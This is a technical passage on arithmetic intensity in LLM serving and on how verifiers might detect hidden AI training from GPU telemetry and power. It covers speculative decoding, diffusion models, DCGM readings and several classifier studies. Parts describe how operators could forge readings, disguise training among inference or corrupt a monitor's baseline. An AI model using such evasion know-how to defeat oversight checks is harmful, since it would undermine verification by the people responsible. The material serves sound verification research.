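When a drafted token is rejected, the main model's arithmetic on it is wasted. Cheng and colleagues had drafters propose seven tokens at a time to Qwen3-4B, so a pass could produce at most eight. With their own drafter, a pass produced an average of 5.6 tokens for mathematics, 5.1 for code and 3.5 for chat. In chat, more than half of the main model's arithmetic went into positions that the server discarded, and an inspector counting operations would include that arithmetic.

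### Where the guesses come from

The original method uses a smaller model as the drafter, such as a one-billion-weight Llama for Llama 3-70B. Liu and colleagues give the expected speed-up if the server accepts each proposal with probability a and one drafting step takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass:

speed-up = (1 − a^(k+1)) / ((1 − a)(1 + kc))

For Llama 3-70B on a set of school mathematics problems, a was 75% and c about 12.5%. With three drafted tokens, a pass yields 2.7 tokens and the round takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary step, so decoding should run about twice as fast. For Qwen3-8B, a was 81% but c was about 37.5%, and the speed-up falls to 1.4, because it is hard to make a drafter much faster than a main model that is already small. The formula also assumes that checking k + 1 positions takes no longer than processing one, which holds only while the main model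 is memory-bound.

Newer drafters avoid running a second full model:

- N-gram drafting copies phrases that have already appeared in the conversation. It costs almost nothing and works best for editing code, where much of the output repeats the input.
- EAGLE adds a small trained layer that drafts from the main model's internal results. An example in vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) uses it to draft three tokens at a time for Kimi K2.6.
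- Multi-token prediction (MTP) trains extra output heads together with the main model, so the drafter comes with it. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* reports that developers now ship such heads in frontier models and can convert ordinary models into MTP drafters.
- DSpark, DeepSeek's drafter, guesses a whole block in one pass and then adjusts each guess to fit the one before it.

In August 2026, vLLM (2026) described five drafting methods that it supports, including EAGLE-3, DSpark and two forms of MTP. DeepSeek uses DSpark to serve customers. Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran 60 to 85% faster for each user with DSpark than with the company's earlier MTP drafter, at the same total output. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company also uses DSpark to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, so it raises arithmetic intensity on chips that generate training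 data as well as on those that serve the public.

### The effect on intensity

With n requests and k drafted tokens each, N is n(k + 1), because each read of the weights is used for k + 1 positions per request. With 8-bit weights, the weight multiplications have an intensity of about 2n(k + 1) FLOP per byte. This doesn't depend on the acceptance rate, since rejected tokens raise the intensity as much as accepted ones, though they don't make the answer arrive sooner.

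Attention can benefit too, because all k + 1 positions belong to the same conversation and need the same key-value cache. If the software loads each piece of the cache once and uses it for every position, attention also does k + 1 times as much arithmetic per byte. Adding users doesn't have this effect, because each user has a separate cache.

The table applies both effects to the H200 serving Llama 3-70B with 8-bit weights, a 16-bit cache and 4,000 tokens of context, where 54 requests fill the memory. It leaves out the drafter's work, which is small for an MTP head. The last column assumes the software rereads the cache for every position.

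| Requests | Drafted tokens each | Tokens per pass | Weights only (FLOP per byte) | Whole pass, shared cache read | Whole pass, separate cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| 54 | 0 | 54 | 108 | 58 | 58 |
| 54 | 2 | 162 | 324 | 173 | 86 |
| 54 | 6 | 378 | 756 | 404 | 101 |

For one user, drafting six tokens raises the ratio sevenfold, but only to about 3% of the machine balance of 412. With 54 requests, drafting six tokens raises the ratio for the whole pass from 58 to 404, close to the balance, if the positions share one cache read. The customers and the answers are the same as in the row with no drafting.

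The pass wouldn't run at the chip's peak, because its two parts have different limits. The weight multiplications would take about 27 milliseconds of arithmetic and reading the caches another 15, for a total of 42 milliseconds, compared with 29 without drafting. If the server accepted 75% of proposals, each pass would produce about 3.5 tokens per request, so drafting would still make generation about 2.4 times as fast.

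### The speculation sweep in PAPI

He and colleagues, whose batch-size measurements with OPT-30B appeared earlier, also fixed the batch at 32 requests on the A100 and varied the speculation length (the tokens each request contributes to a pass) from 2 to 8. The weight layers became compute-bound when the length exceeded 6. The simple estimate of intensity, requests times length, is already 192 FLOP per byte at a length of 6, above the A100's balance of 161, so the reported crossing comes slightly later than this estimate implies. On GPT-3 66B, they found that the estimate closely matched the actual intensity except in very large batches, where it was a little high.

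Attention stayed memory-bound at every length. He and colleagues describe its intensity as increasing only slightly, but the one attention figure they give suggests that it rose nearly in proportion to the number of tokens checked, as in the ideal case. With 4 requests and a length of 8, attention had an intensity of 7.0. OPT-30B uses ordinary multi-head attention, which does about 1 FLOP per byte at 16 bits with one token per pass, so perfect sharing across eight tokens would give 8. Attention remained far below 161 because its intensity began so low.

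Latent attention starts at a much higher intensity. Liao and colleagues calculate about 242 FLOP per byte at 16 bits with one token per pass and 484 with two. The H100's balance at that precision is 295, so a single drafted token raises this step's intensity from below the balance to above it.

### Why servers draft less when they are busy

Drafting adds almost no time while a chip waits on memory, because its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Once the chip is compute-bound, every drafted token takes time from other work. If the time for a pass grew exactly in proportion to the number of positions, a drafted token would never be worth checking, because a guess is less certain to be useful than each request's own next token. In real passes, part of the time goes into reading caches and doesn't grow with drafting, so a few likely guesses can still be worth checking.

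Measurements show the benefit shrinking as batches grow:

- Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speed-up for Llama 3.1-8B on the mathematics problems fell from 1.73 with one request to 1.21 with 128. A method that checked 21 branching guesses at once was slower than ordinary decoding by 64 requests.
- *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speed-up of more than 2.5 for a coding agent with one request at a time, but a slowdown when the maximum batch exceeded 32.
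- *Nightjar* (2025) measured a loss of up to 30% at high load.

The speed-up from speculative decoding does not always shrink as batches grow. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports a greater speed-up in large batches than in small ones for Llama 3.1-8B, but the reverse for Llama 4 Maverick. Long contexts keep even large batches memory-bound, which leaves arithmetic capacity idle, so it can be used to check guessed tokens.

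Some servers now choose the number of drafted tokens at every step. In DSpark, the drafter estimates the chance that each drafted token will be accepted by multiplying its own chance by those of all the drafted tokens before it. The scheduler then adds drafted tokens from all the requests to the pass, most likely first. It uses a table of how long passes of different sizes take on that machine, and stops when one more token would lower the expected output per second. The engineers who added this to vLLM (2026) found that the seventh drafted token for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was accepted less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the first. Their server used long drafts when it had few requests and short ones when it had many, and drafting still helped at 256 simultaneous requests.

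Speculation can also lead operators to run larger batches. Each user gets text faster, so the operator can add users until the speed falls back to its old level. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Speculative decoding* compares NVIDIA's GB200 with and without MTP at equal speed per user. At one speed, each chip produced 9,479 tokens per second with MTP and 5,722 without. At two other speeds, each produced 9,479 with MTP versus 482 without, and 8,616 versus 188. Because the speed per user was equal, each chip must have served more users with MTP, in about the same proportion. Both the drafting and the larger batch would raise arithmetic intensity.

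### What a verifier would see

Batch sizes depend on request traffic, as *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) also notes, so without drafting, a service's ratio would rise at midday and fall at night. A training run doesn't follow customer demand, so this daily pattern might help a verifier recognise a service.

Adaptive drafting can make arithmetic intensity depend less on the number of requests. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times for each token, and tests a simple rule that limits a pass to eight positions while there are at most eight requests. Two requests draft three tokens each, four requests draft one each, and eight draft none. Each case processes eight tokens per pass, so the weight multiplications have the same arithmetic intensity. With 32 requests, drafting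 a fixed four tokens per request ran at 0.75 times the speed of ordinary decoding, while the rule ran at 1.01 times.

A software change could have the opposite effect. If the operator of the H200 in the table turned on six-token drafting, the ratio would rise from 58 to as much as 404 with no change in customers, model or hardware. A verifier with an earlier baseline might conclude that the operator had started training. The scheduler from He and colleagues can track the ratio because it has the number of requests and the speculation length at each step. An outside verifier would have these numbers only if the operator supplied them.

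### Diffusion language models

Speculative decoding still uses a model that writes from left to right, whereas diffusion language models start with a sequence of blanks or random tokens and revise all the positions together over many passes. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the basic form every position attends to every other, including later ones, so the model can't use an ordinary key-value cache. It reprocesses the prompt and the whole answer in each pass, which makes each pass much like prefill.

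As a compromise, the model can write the answer in blocks. It finishes one block before starting the next, revises all the tokens within a block together, and reads the earlier text from a cache. The intensity then depends on the block size rather than the length of the text.

*CDLM* (2025) calculates the intensity of all three approaches for models of about 8 billion weights, with a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer. The calculation leaves out prompt processing and ignores memory capacity limits.

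| Way of writing | Intensity with one request (FLOP per byte) | With more requests |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 1.0 | 71 at 128 requests, still memory-bound |
| Diffusion in blocks of 16 | 15.8 | Compute-bound from about 16 requests |
| Diffusion in blocks of 32 | 31.1 | Compute-bound from about 8 requests |
| Diffusion over the whole text | 439 | About 1,040 at 128 requests |

Whole-text diffusion is compute-bound even with a single user, because its arithmetic intensity is more than twice the H200's 16-bit balance of 206. A service using it would have no memory-bound phase for an inspector to find unless its texts were very short. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of an A6000, sequences of up to about 128 tokens were still close to memory-bound.

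Much of this arithmetic produces little text, because open diffusion models usually take as many passes as there are tokens in the answer. In *CDLM*'s example, the model would process 768 positions for every token it kept. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, cite a test in which Llama 3 8B generated text 13.7 times as fast as LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size. In their own tests, LLaDA's total speed stayed flat as they added requests, because it was compute-bound from the start. A block-diffusion model that could settle several tokens per pass was faster than Llama with one request, but Llama was faster once the batch grew beyond two to four requests.

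Operators of large services therefore have little reason to switch, and Peng and colleagues say that slow inference has greatly limited the use of diffusion models. In late 2025, Kim and colleagues described Google's Gemini Diffusion as experimental. Inception Labs' Mercury is a closed model. Google and Inception Labs both claimed up to tenfold gains in speed and cost over strong conventional models. Research on serving diffusion models continues, for example in *TeDiServe* (2026).

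Diffusion models may reach more users as drafters. *D-REAL* (2026) cites two 2026 systems, DiffuSpec and SpecDiff-2, in which a diffusion model proposes tokens and a conventional model checks them. The conventional model's intensity depends on how many proposed tokens it checks, as with any other drafter.

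## Can the ratio be read from outside the chip?

The ratios so far come from known numbers of operations and bytes, and an outside verifier rarely has either. Monitoring software does collect readings of how busy each part of a chip is and how much power it draws, so the verifier would have to work back from those. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), the usual tool for its chips, reports four kinds of activity:

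- **Tensor activity** is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplying cores are working.
- **Memory activity** is the share of cycles in which data moves to or from main memory.
- **SM activity** is the share of time in which a processor block (a streaming multiprocessor, or SM) has at least one group of threads in progress, averaged over all the blocks.
- **GPU utilisation** is the share of time in which at least one operation is running anywhere on the chip.

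*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge such readings. The calculations below assume that the readings are genuine.

### Dividing tensor activity by memory activity

Multiplying tensor activity by the chip's peak rate gives a rough calculation speed, and multiplying memory activity by the memory bandwidth gives the traffic. Dividing the two gives:

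intensity ≈ machine balance × (tensor activity / memory activity)

An H200 calculating in 8 bits with 40% tensor activity and 20% memory activity runs at about 824 FLOP per byte. A job is compute-bound when its tensor activity is higher than its memory activity. Idle time doesn't affect the ratio, because it lowers both readings in the same proportion. The verifier can tell whether a job is compute-bound without knowing the number format, because the peak rate and the machine balance change in proportion.

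This is the closest of the usual proxies, but it has its own errors. Tensor activity includes wasted work, such as the padding that Ma and colleagues found in single-user decode. The two readings also have different practical limits. *Workload Classification & Health States*, the documentation for a monitoring tool from Harvard's Kempner Institute, gives about 93% for fully loaded tensor cores and about 80% for memory. With those limits, the H200 changes from memory-bound to compute-bound at about 479 FLOP per byte, compared with 412 using the advertised figures.

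The verifier must also count the right kind of arithmetic. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues applied the method to 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with NVIDIA A100s. They classed each sample as compute-bound or memory-bound and labeled each job by the majority of its samples, which made 81% of the jobs memory-bound.

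That headline figure counts only double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which is common in scientific simulation. An AI job calculating in 16 bits does almost none of this, so it would be labeled memory-bound however hard its tensor cores were working. Cankur and colleagues report roughly 80% for the other kinds of arithmetic too, so the overall figure seems robust, but individual jobs may be mislabeled.

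### GPU utilisation and SM activity

GPU utilisation is close to useless for estimating intensity because it can stay high even in memory-bound work. SM activity is more detailed, but it counts threads stalled waiting for memory, so a memory-bound chip can have high SM activity while its arithmetic units do very little. Across the Perlmutter jobs, SM activity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with memory activity and 0.77 with double-precision activity. It rises with both operations and bytes, so it gives little information about their ratio.

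The Kempner tool also combines readings into a single "Real Utilization" score, which adds tensor and memory activity with different weights. Suppose two chips both have 100% SM activity and are always running some operation, but one has 93% tensor and 10% memory activity and the other has 13% and 80%. The tool's default weights for AI work give them scores of 80 and 66. Its weights for memory-heavy work give 63 and 83, which reverses the order. An inspector who received only the score could not recover the ratio.

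### What a one-second average hides

Suppose the earlier H200, which decodes Llama 3-70B at 8 bits for 32 users with 4,000 tokens of context each, interrupts decode to process each new prompt in one pass. During decode, memory is active all the time and the tensor cores about 13% of the time. During prefill, the tensor cores are active all the time and memory only a small part of it. Software that averages activity over each second reports one figure for memory and one for the tensor cores, covering both phases.

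The table assumes ideal speeds and leaves out the attention arithmetic in prefill.

| New prompt tokens in the second | Time spent on prefill | Tensor activity | Memory activity | Estimated intensity (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13% | 100% | 53 |
| 1,400 | 10% | 22% | 92% | 97 |
| 3,500 | 25% | 35% | 78% | 184 |
| 7,100 | 50% | 56% | 54% | 431 |
| 10,600 | 75% | 78% | 30% | 1,070 |

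With 7,100 new tokens, the chip spends half the second at about 5,200 FLOP per byte and the other half in decode, at 53. The average is 431, almost exactly the machine balance, although the chip never ran near that ratio. The average is much closer to the decode figure because decode moves 2.4 of the 2.6 terabytes.

Averaging hides the optimiser update in the same way. In the earlier example of an H200 training one billion weights on 8,192 tokens per step, each step takes about 55 milliseconds, and the memory-bound update takes up the last 5.8. A one-second average covers 18 steps and gives 90% tensor activity and 17% memory activity. The intensity estimated from these averages is about five times the machine balance, even though the chip fell below 1 FLOP per byte during each of the 18 updates.

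The inference server in the table would show the same readings as the training chip, 90% and 17%, if it spent 89% of the second on prefill. That means taking in about 12,600 new tokens.

The available tools limit how fast an observer can sample. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) lists the intervals for the tools that cloud operators use. DCGM can take a reading every 100 milliseconds at best, which is nearly as long as two of the training steps above, and it needs access to the software on the machine. Readings that bypass that software come every 5 seconds or more for a single GPU, every 1 to 5 seconds for a server and every 2 seconds for a row of racks. Perlmutter's operators record a sample every 10 seconds. The phases of inference last only milliseconds, according to *TAPAS* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

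Even when sampled every 100 milliseconds, the readings don't line up in time. Patel and colleagues found that power readings were instantaneous, whereas SM and tensor activity readings covered an interval and arrived late, so the researchers had to match the peaks by hand. An inspector who compared power with tensor activity without this correction could attribute a burst of power to the wrong phase.

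### Does power follow the ratio?

A verifier can measure a server's power with an external meter, but arithmetic and memory traffic both use energy. On Perlmutter, a job's average power had a rank correlation of 0.72 with memory activity and 0.71 with double-precision activity.

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, give a formula for a chip that is always busy with one kind of work or the other:

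average power = f × P_c + (1 − f) × P_m

Here f is the share of time the chip is compute-bound, P_c is its power when the arithmetic units are saturated, and P_m is its power when the memory is saturated. If P_c and P_m are equal, a power reading can't be used to estimate f. If P_c is much higher than P_m, a power reading could give a fair estimate. Published measurements differ on the size of that gap.

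Zhan and colleagues found that average power barely changed with the share of time spent on decode. They ran small models that describe images, one request at a time, on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a module for robots. When they asked a one-billion-weight model for a full description, decode took 91% of the time and the module drew 14.6 watts on average. When they asked for a one-word answer, decode took 4% of the time and the module drew 14.8 watts. They explain that the memory system draws enough power during decode to make up for the idle arithmetic units.

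Zhan and colleagues ran the module in its 15-watt mode, which may have reduced the difference, since both readings are just under 15 watts. They also tested a laptop GPU, where power varied by less than 5% for each model as the images got larger. But decode used 86 to 97% of the energy in those tests at a typical image size, so they included little prefill to compare with decode. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether their energy findings extend to servers that process many requests together.

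Measurements on data-centre chips do show a power gap between prefill and decode. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran the two phases on separate B200s in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*. They describe prefill power as rising towards the chip's rated limit, and decode power as flat and well below it. Their company sells power-control software, which they tested mainly on mixture-of-experts models. It saved only about a fifth as much on a dense model, so the gap may be smaller for dense models.

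*POLCA* (2023), an older Microsoft study by Patel, Choukse and colleagues, found the same pattern in A100s serving several models. Power jumped at the start of each request, often past the rated limit. The jump usually lasted less than a second, and power was then lower and steadier while the model generated its answer. Longer prompts raised the peak considerably but hardly changed the average, because decode took most of the time.

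*POLCA* also compares whole clusters in production. Training clusters peaked at 97% of the power the data centre had set aside for them, and inference clusters at 79%. Training chips work in step and so peak together, while prompts reach different inference servers at different moments, so the difference doesn't directly measure arithmetic intensity. A single inference chip processing a prompt can draw as much power as a training chip.

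Training doesn't always come close to the limit either. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers training an image classifier and a 13-billion-weight language model peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below their rated power. The batch size changed the power draw significantly.

The Perlmutter study seems to suggest the opposite. Among jobs that used similar numbers of GPU-hours (chips multiplied by hours), the memory-bound ones tended to use more energy than the compute-bound ones. Cankur and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which moving data to and from main memory used much more energy than arithmetic. That would make P_m high, as on the Jetson.

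A simpler explanation is that the compute-bound jobs may have used less energy because they left their chips idle for longer. GPU-hours include idle time, when a chip uses little energy. The study reports how unsteadily each job used its chips, measured as one minus the ratio of average to peak GPU utilisation for the least steady chip in the job. The median was 0.89 for compute-bound jobs and 0.53 for memory-bound ones, so at least one chip in a typical compute-bound job averaged only about 11% of its peak utilisation, compared with 47% in a typical memory-bound job. The compute-bound jobs were also mostly scientific, so the result is weak evidence about how much power language models draw in training or inference.

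The studies measured different things. Zhan and colleagues compared average power on a small module in a low-power mode, and Kim and colleagues compared separate groups of large chips. *POLCA*'s cluster figures are peaks that depend on timing, and the Perlmutter figures are total energy for jobs that were often idle. The B200 and A100 results are the most relevant to an inspector in an AI data centre, and they suggest that a chip drawing steady power well below its rated power is probably decoding.

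The reverse inference is weaker. High power is consistent with training or with prefill. Idle time also lowers average power, whereas it cancels out of the ratio of tensor to memory activity. Suppose a training chip draws its full rated power for half of each step, then waits for the network at 20% of the rating, the level to which one model's power fell at the end of each training step in the *POLCA* tests. Its average power is 60% of the rating, the same as that of a chip decoding steadily at that level.

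An operator can also change a chip's power without changing the job. Kim and colleagues limited the clock speed of the prefill chips and the power of the decode chips while serving a model with 480 billion weights. In their balanced setting, the system produced 20% more tokens per joule, and the average request took 3.5% longer. The model still needed the same operations and bytes for each token, so its arithmetic intensity did not change. An inspector who had recorded the power draw before the change would need a new baseline.

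### The Kempner Institute's rules

The Kempner tool gives an example of how engineers turn these readings into labels. It sorts each GPU into one of 12 categories by testing a list of rules in order, and the first rule that fits decides the label. Four of them matter most here:

| Place in the list | Label | Tensor activity | SM activity | Memory activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tensor-heavy compute | At least 50% | At least 60% | Any |
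| 3 | Tensor compute | At least 15% | At least 40% | Any |
| 6 | Memory-bound | Any | Below 50% | At least 50% |
| 7 | Compute-heavy | Any | At least 80% | Any |

The documentation describes the "tensor-heavy compute" category as "DL training or large-scale inference at peak tensor throughput", where DL stands for deep learning. The training chip with 90% tensor activity and the server that spent 89% of its time on prompts would both get this label. The server that split its time equally between prefill and decode, with 56% tensor activity, would also get it if its SM activity was at least 60%.

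The rules also never divide tensor activity by memory activity. At 1,400 new prompt tokens per second, the server in the earlier table has 22% tensor activity and 92% memory activity, which gives an estimated intensity of 97. The server is clearly memory-bound, but the tool would label it "tensor compute" because that rule comes first.

Pure decode could get an even more misleading label. Its tensor activity of 13% is too low for the tensor categories. If stalled threads keep SM activity above 80%, the tool labels the chip "compute-heavy". If the chip often waits for the host computer to launch the next operation, as the H200 did in Ma and colleagues' tests, SM activity might fall below the 50% limit for "memory-bound", and the same job would get that label instead.

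The Kempner Institute designed these categories to help users see whether they are using their GPUs well, and for that purpose training and heavy inference can share a label. A verifier trying to tell them apart would need other evidence, or a classifier that combines many readings over time.

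## How accurately have detectors separated training from inference?

A detector can use how a chip's power or activity changes over several seconds, rather than relying only on one ratio or a fixed rule. In four tests published in 2026, such detectors recognised undisguised training well over 90% of the time. How much arithmetic intensity contributed to that success depends on which kind of inference the researchers compared with training, because small-batch decode has a far lower ratio than training but prefill does not.

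### Classifiers that learn from labelled examples

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. The 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours and included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other jobs, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Rahman and Tajdari disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

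The researchers recorded nine readings once a second from NVML, NVIDIA's basic monitoring interface: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Collecting these doesn't noticeably slow the job, whereas a more detailed profiling tool that reads counters for each operation adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time.

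Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into 30-second windows and turned each window into 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. They then labelled each window with a random forest, a set of decision trees (here 400) that are each fitted to a different random sample of the examples and vote on the answer. They fitted the forest to four-fifths of the runs, scored it on the rest, and repeated this until they had scored every run.

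The forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. With five-second windows, accuracy was almost the same, at 98.15%.

When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the forest to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate every time. But a forest fitted to a single consumer card often misclassified more than half the windows from data-centre chips.

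Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip, so the operator's software couldn't forge the readings. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings per second. The recordings covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training.

Their classifier used two random forests, the first to decide whether the chip was doing AI work and the second to decide whether that work was training. On models that weren't used to fit the forests, it labelled 97% of recordings correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Its 30 features described the shape of the signal, such as how its energy was spread over different frequencies, and none depended on the signal's size, so the classifier didn't need training to draw more power than inference. Accuracy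 was still 95% with only one reading in 256, so it didn't need such fast sampling.

### The one test of intensity by itself

None of the nine NVML readings counts calculations, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could not have computed arithmetic intensity. The closest reading, tensor activity, comes from DCGM, and they suggest it only as an extra source of evidence.

The features were designed with arithmetic intensity in mind. One layer, called the roofline layer, uses average power and average utilisation and is meant to identify jobs whose arithmetic intensity is similar to training's. A second layer uses timing to separate the jobs within that group. Power can be high in both compute-bound and memory-bound work, so the first layer is a rough substitute for arithmetic intensity.

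For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose a two-stage version. The first stage uses every feature to separate AI work from everything else. The second separates training from inference and leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, because these differ between chips and an operator could imitate them. They write that the second stage uses only the shape and regularity of the signal, so it does not use the roofline layer directly. The 98.2% figure appears to come from a single forest with all 166 features, so the absolute levels may have contributed to that accuracy.

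How much these features helped is unclear. Rahman and Tajdari mention an analysis of which features mattered most, but the figure they cite shows detection rates for different disguises instead. A simple linear model with the same features reached 89.8%, so the forest gained a good deal from combining them.

In an appendix, they test arithmetic intensity alone, which none of the other three studies does. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran on an H100 NVL, 101 (35.3%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range covered by a set of training runs.

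The overlap matched what the intensity formula predicts. Prefill with 32-bit numbers had almost exactly the same intensity as training. Image-recognition networks moved into the training range as the batch size grew, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were in that range even with a single image. Changing the number format also changed the intensity without changing the task. Decode stayed memory-bound because of its key-value cache.

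The 35.3% depends on the mix of configurations tested, 115 for prefill and only 30 for decode, so it isn't an estimate of the false alarm rate in a data centre. The language models were all versions of GPT-2, which is far smaller than the models companies serve today, and the training runs used 32-bit numbers rather than the usual 16-bit. Because those training runs define the range, the test also doesn't show how much real training would fall outside it.

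Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a detector has to use changes over time. They also argue that power is useful because training takes three times as much calculation per token as inference, but that claim is about total work and has no bearing on arithmetic intensity.

### A memory-bound phase that marks training

For inference, the chip in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings ran forward passes over whole passages, as in prefill, and did no decoding. The batch size was the same as in training. For most of the models, it was 8 passages of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens per pass.

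Both jobs should therefore be compute-bound, and inference should have the higher ratio, as in the earlier comparison of prefill and training. The data included no decode, so the large gap between decode and training could not have contributed to the 97% accuracy.

Training stood out most during the optimiser update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the update to be limited by memory bandwidth, which would explain why the chip draws less power then than during the preceding forward and backward passes. The sign of training is therefore a brief drop in arithmetic intensity, rather than high intensity, which occurs in both training and inference.

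The researchers did not count operations or bytes, so the link to memory bandwidth remains an expectation, though it is consistent with Adam's very low arithmetic intensity. They also made the update easy to find by choosing settings so that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete update. When they accumulated gradients over several batches before an update, they used fewer batches for some models so that the whole cycle fit in a recording. In a run with longer steps, some five-second recordings would contain no update.

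### Honest inference that the classifiers had not met

Both classifiers were trained on a narrow range of inference workloads. Rahman and Tajdari include 264 runs of language models, from the small TinyLlama to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, plus image classification, image generation and speech recognition. They don't give batch sizes for these runs or mention speculative decoding, and they list serving many users at once as a gap. Inference data centres normally do serve many users at once, and large batches, prefill and speculative decoding all raise arithmetic intensity, so the 3.06% false-positive rate may not hold there.

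Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, provides some evidence of how detection could fail. Kimpson refitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings, one using only honest workloads and the other also using disguised training, then applied both to new recordings from an H200 of the same type.

| Kimpson's recordings | Flagged by the version fitted to honest work | Flagged by the version also fitted to disguises |
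|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training that ran alongside inference | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |

The first version missed one of the hidden runs completely. The second caught all of them, but it also labelled every window of honest prefill as training. One possible reason, which Kimpson didn't test, is that the disguised recordings contain many forward passes labelled "training", so the forest could have learned to associate forward passes with training.

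The comparison shows that a classifier can perform well in its own test and still fail on a common kind of inference, but it isn't exact. Kimpson's refitted classifier scored 91% on the original data, compared with the published 97%, and the new recordings used a much smaller model, with 168 million weights, and a lower sampling rate.

### Checking a chip against declared work

In the main experiment in Kimpson's paper, the operator declares which jobs a chip will run, the verifier records the chip running them, and any later signal that differs from those recordings raises an alarm. This method does not depend on teaching a detector what training looks like. Scher and Thiergart suggested this kind of baseline, and Kimpson reports finding no earlier experiment that tested it with measurements taken outside the chip.

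The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time on one H200, and all the recordings together lasted 23.4 hours. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a window as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The 25 features again did not depend on the size of the signal. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that only 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work.

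When fitted to all three kinds of declared work, the model flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including disguised training, although the fit included no examples of either. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a test day that contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference. An alarm required three flagged windows out of five. The monitor caught every episode, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

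The model failed when the recordings were incomplete, and the way it failed depended on where the gap was.

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Declared work | 188 hidden episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | One false alarm | All caught |
| Decode | Decode | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time, and flagged all prefill | 164 began with the alarm already on |
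| Decode | Decode, idle | No alarms | All missed |

A verifier would soon notice the failure in the second row, because the alarm never stops. The failure in the third row would be easier to miss. The idle chip looked so unlike decode that it pushed the threshold above the scores of both prefill and training, so the monitor flagged neither. Testing the monitor on a known training job would expose the fault, because this monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, while the working one flagged all of it.

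Training during the reference recordings can also stop the model from detecting some training, without raising any alarms. In one such case the monitor still flagged almost all undisguised training but missed a hidden run, so the check with a known training job would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson concludes that a verifier has to control how the recordings are made.

Arithmetic intensity explains one of these results. When Kimpson left prefill out of the fit, the model flagged all of it. Kimpson attributes this to compute limiting prefill and memory bandwidth limiting decode. That difference shows in the current even after the signal's size is removed.

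High arithmetic intensity alone can't explain how the complete model recognises training. The model flagged training but accepted memory-bound decode and flagged only 1 of 170 high-intensity prefill windows, though those windows had helped to fit it. It also flagged a job that went through every step of training and then discarded each update. An alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared, and non-AI work also triggered alarms.

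The margin between declared work and the best-hidden training was thin, and the test day had only about half an hour of decode and no prefill. Decode also changed from day to day, and in a side experiment, models fitted to a few minutes of one day's decode flagged 29% of decode from other days. A real service runs many models with changing batch sizes and prompt lengths, and Kimpson didn't test how many recordings such a service would need.

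### The rhythm of a whole data centre

A verifier might have only a power meter on the cable that feeds the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked in the building's power supply for the rise and fall that training produces about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging gradients.

The rhythm drifts because a slow or overheating chip delays the whole run. A test for a fixed frequency detected training in 98% of five-minute recordings when the rhythm was steady, 59% when it drifted by about 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% at 0.4. The researchers therefore divided each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measured the power at each frequency in each piece, and searched for the strongest frequency that changed only slowly from piece to piece. This method detected training in at least 96% of recordings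 at every drift they tried, with false alarms on 1% of recordings without a main training run.

The tracker needs at least two meter readings per second, each averaged over half a second or less. It did no better than chance with one reading every two seconds, which is how often cloud operators commonly record the power of a row of racks.

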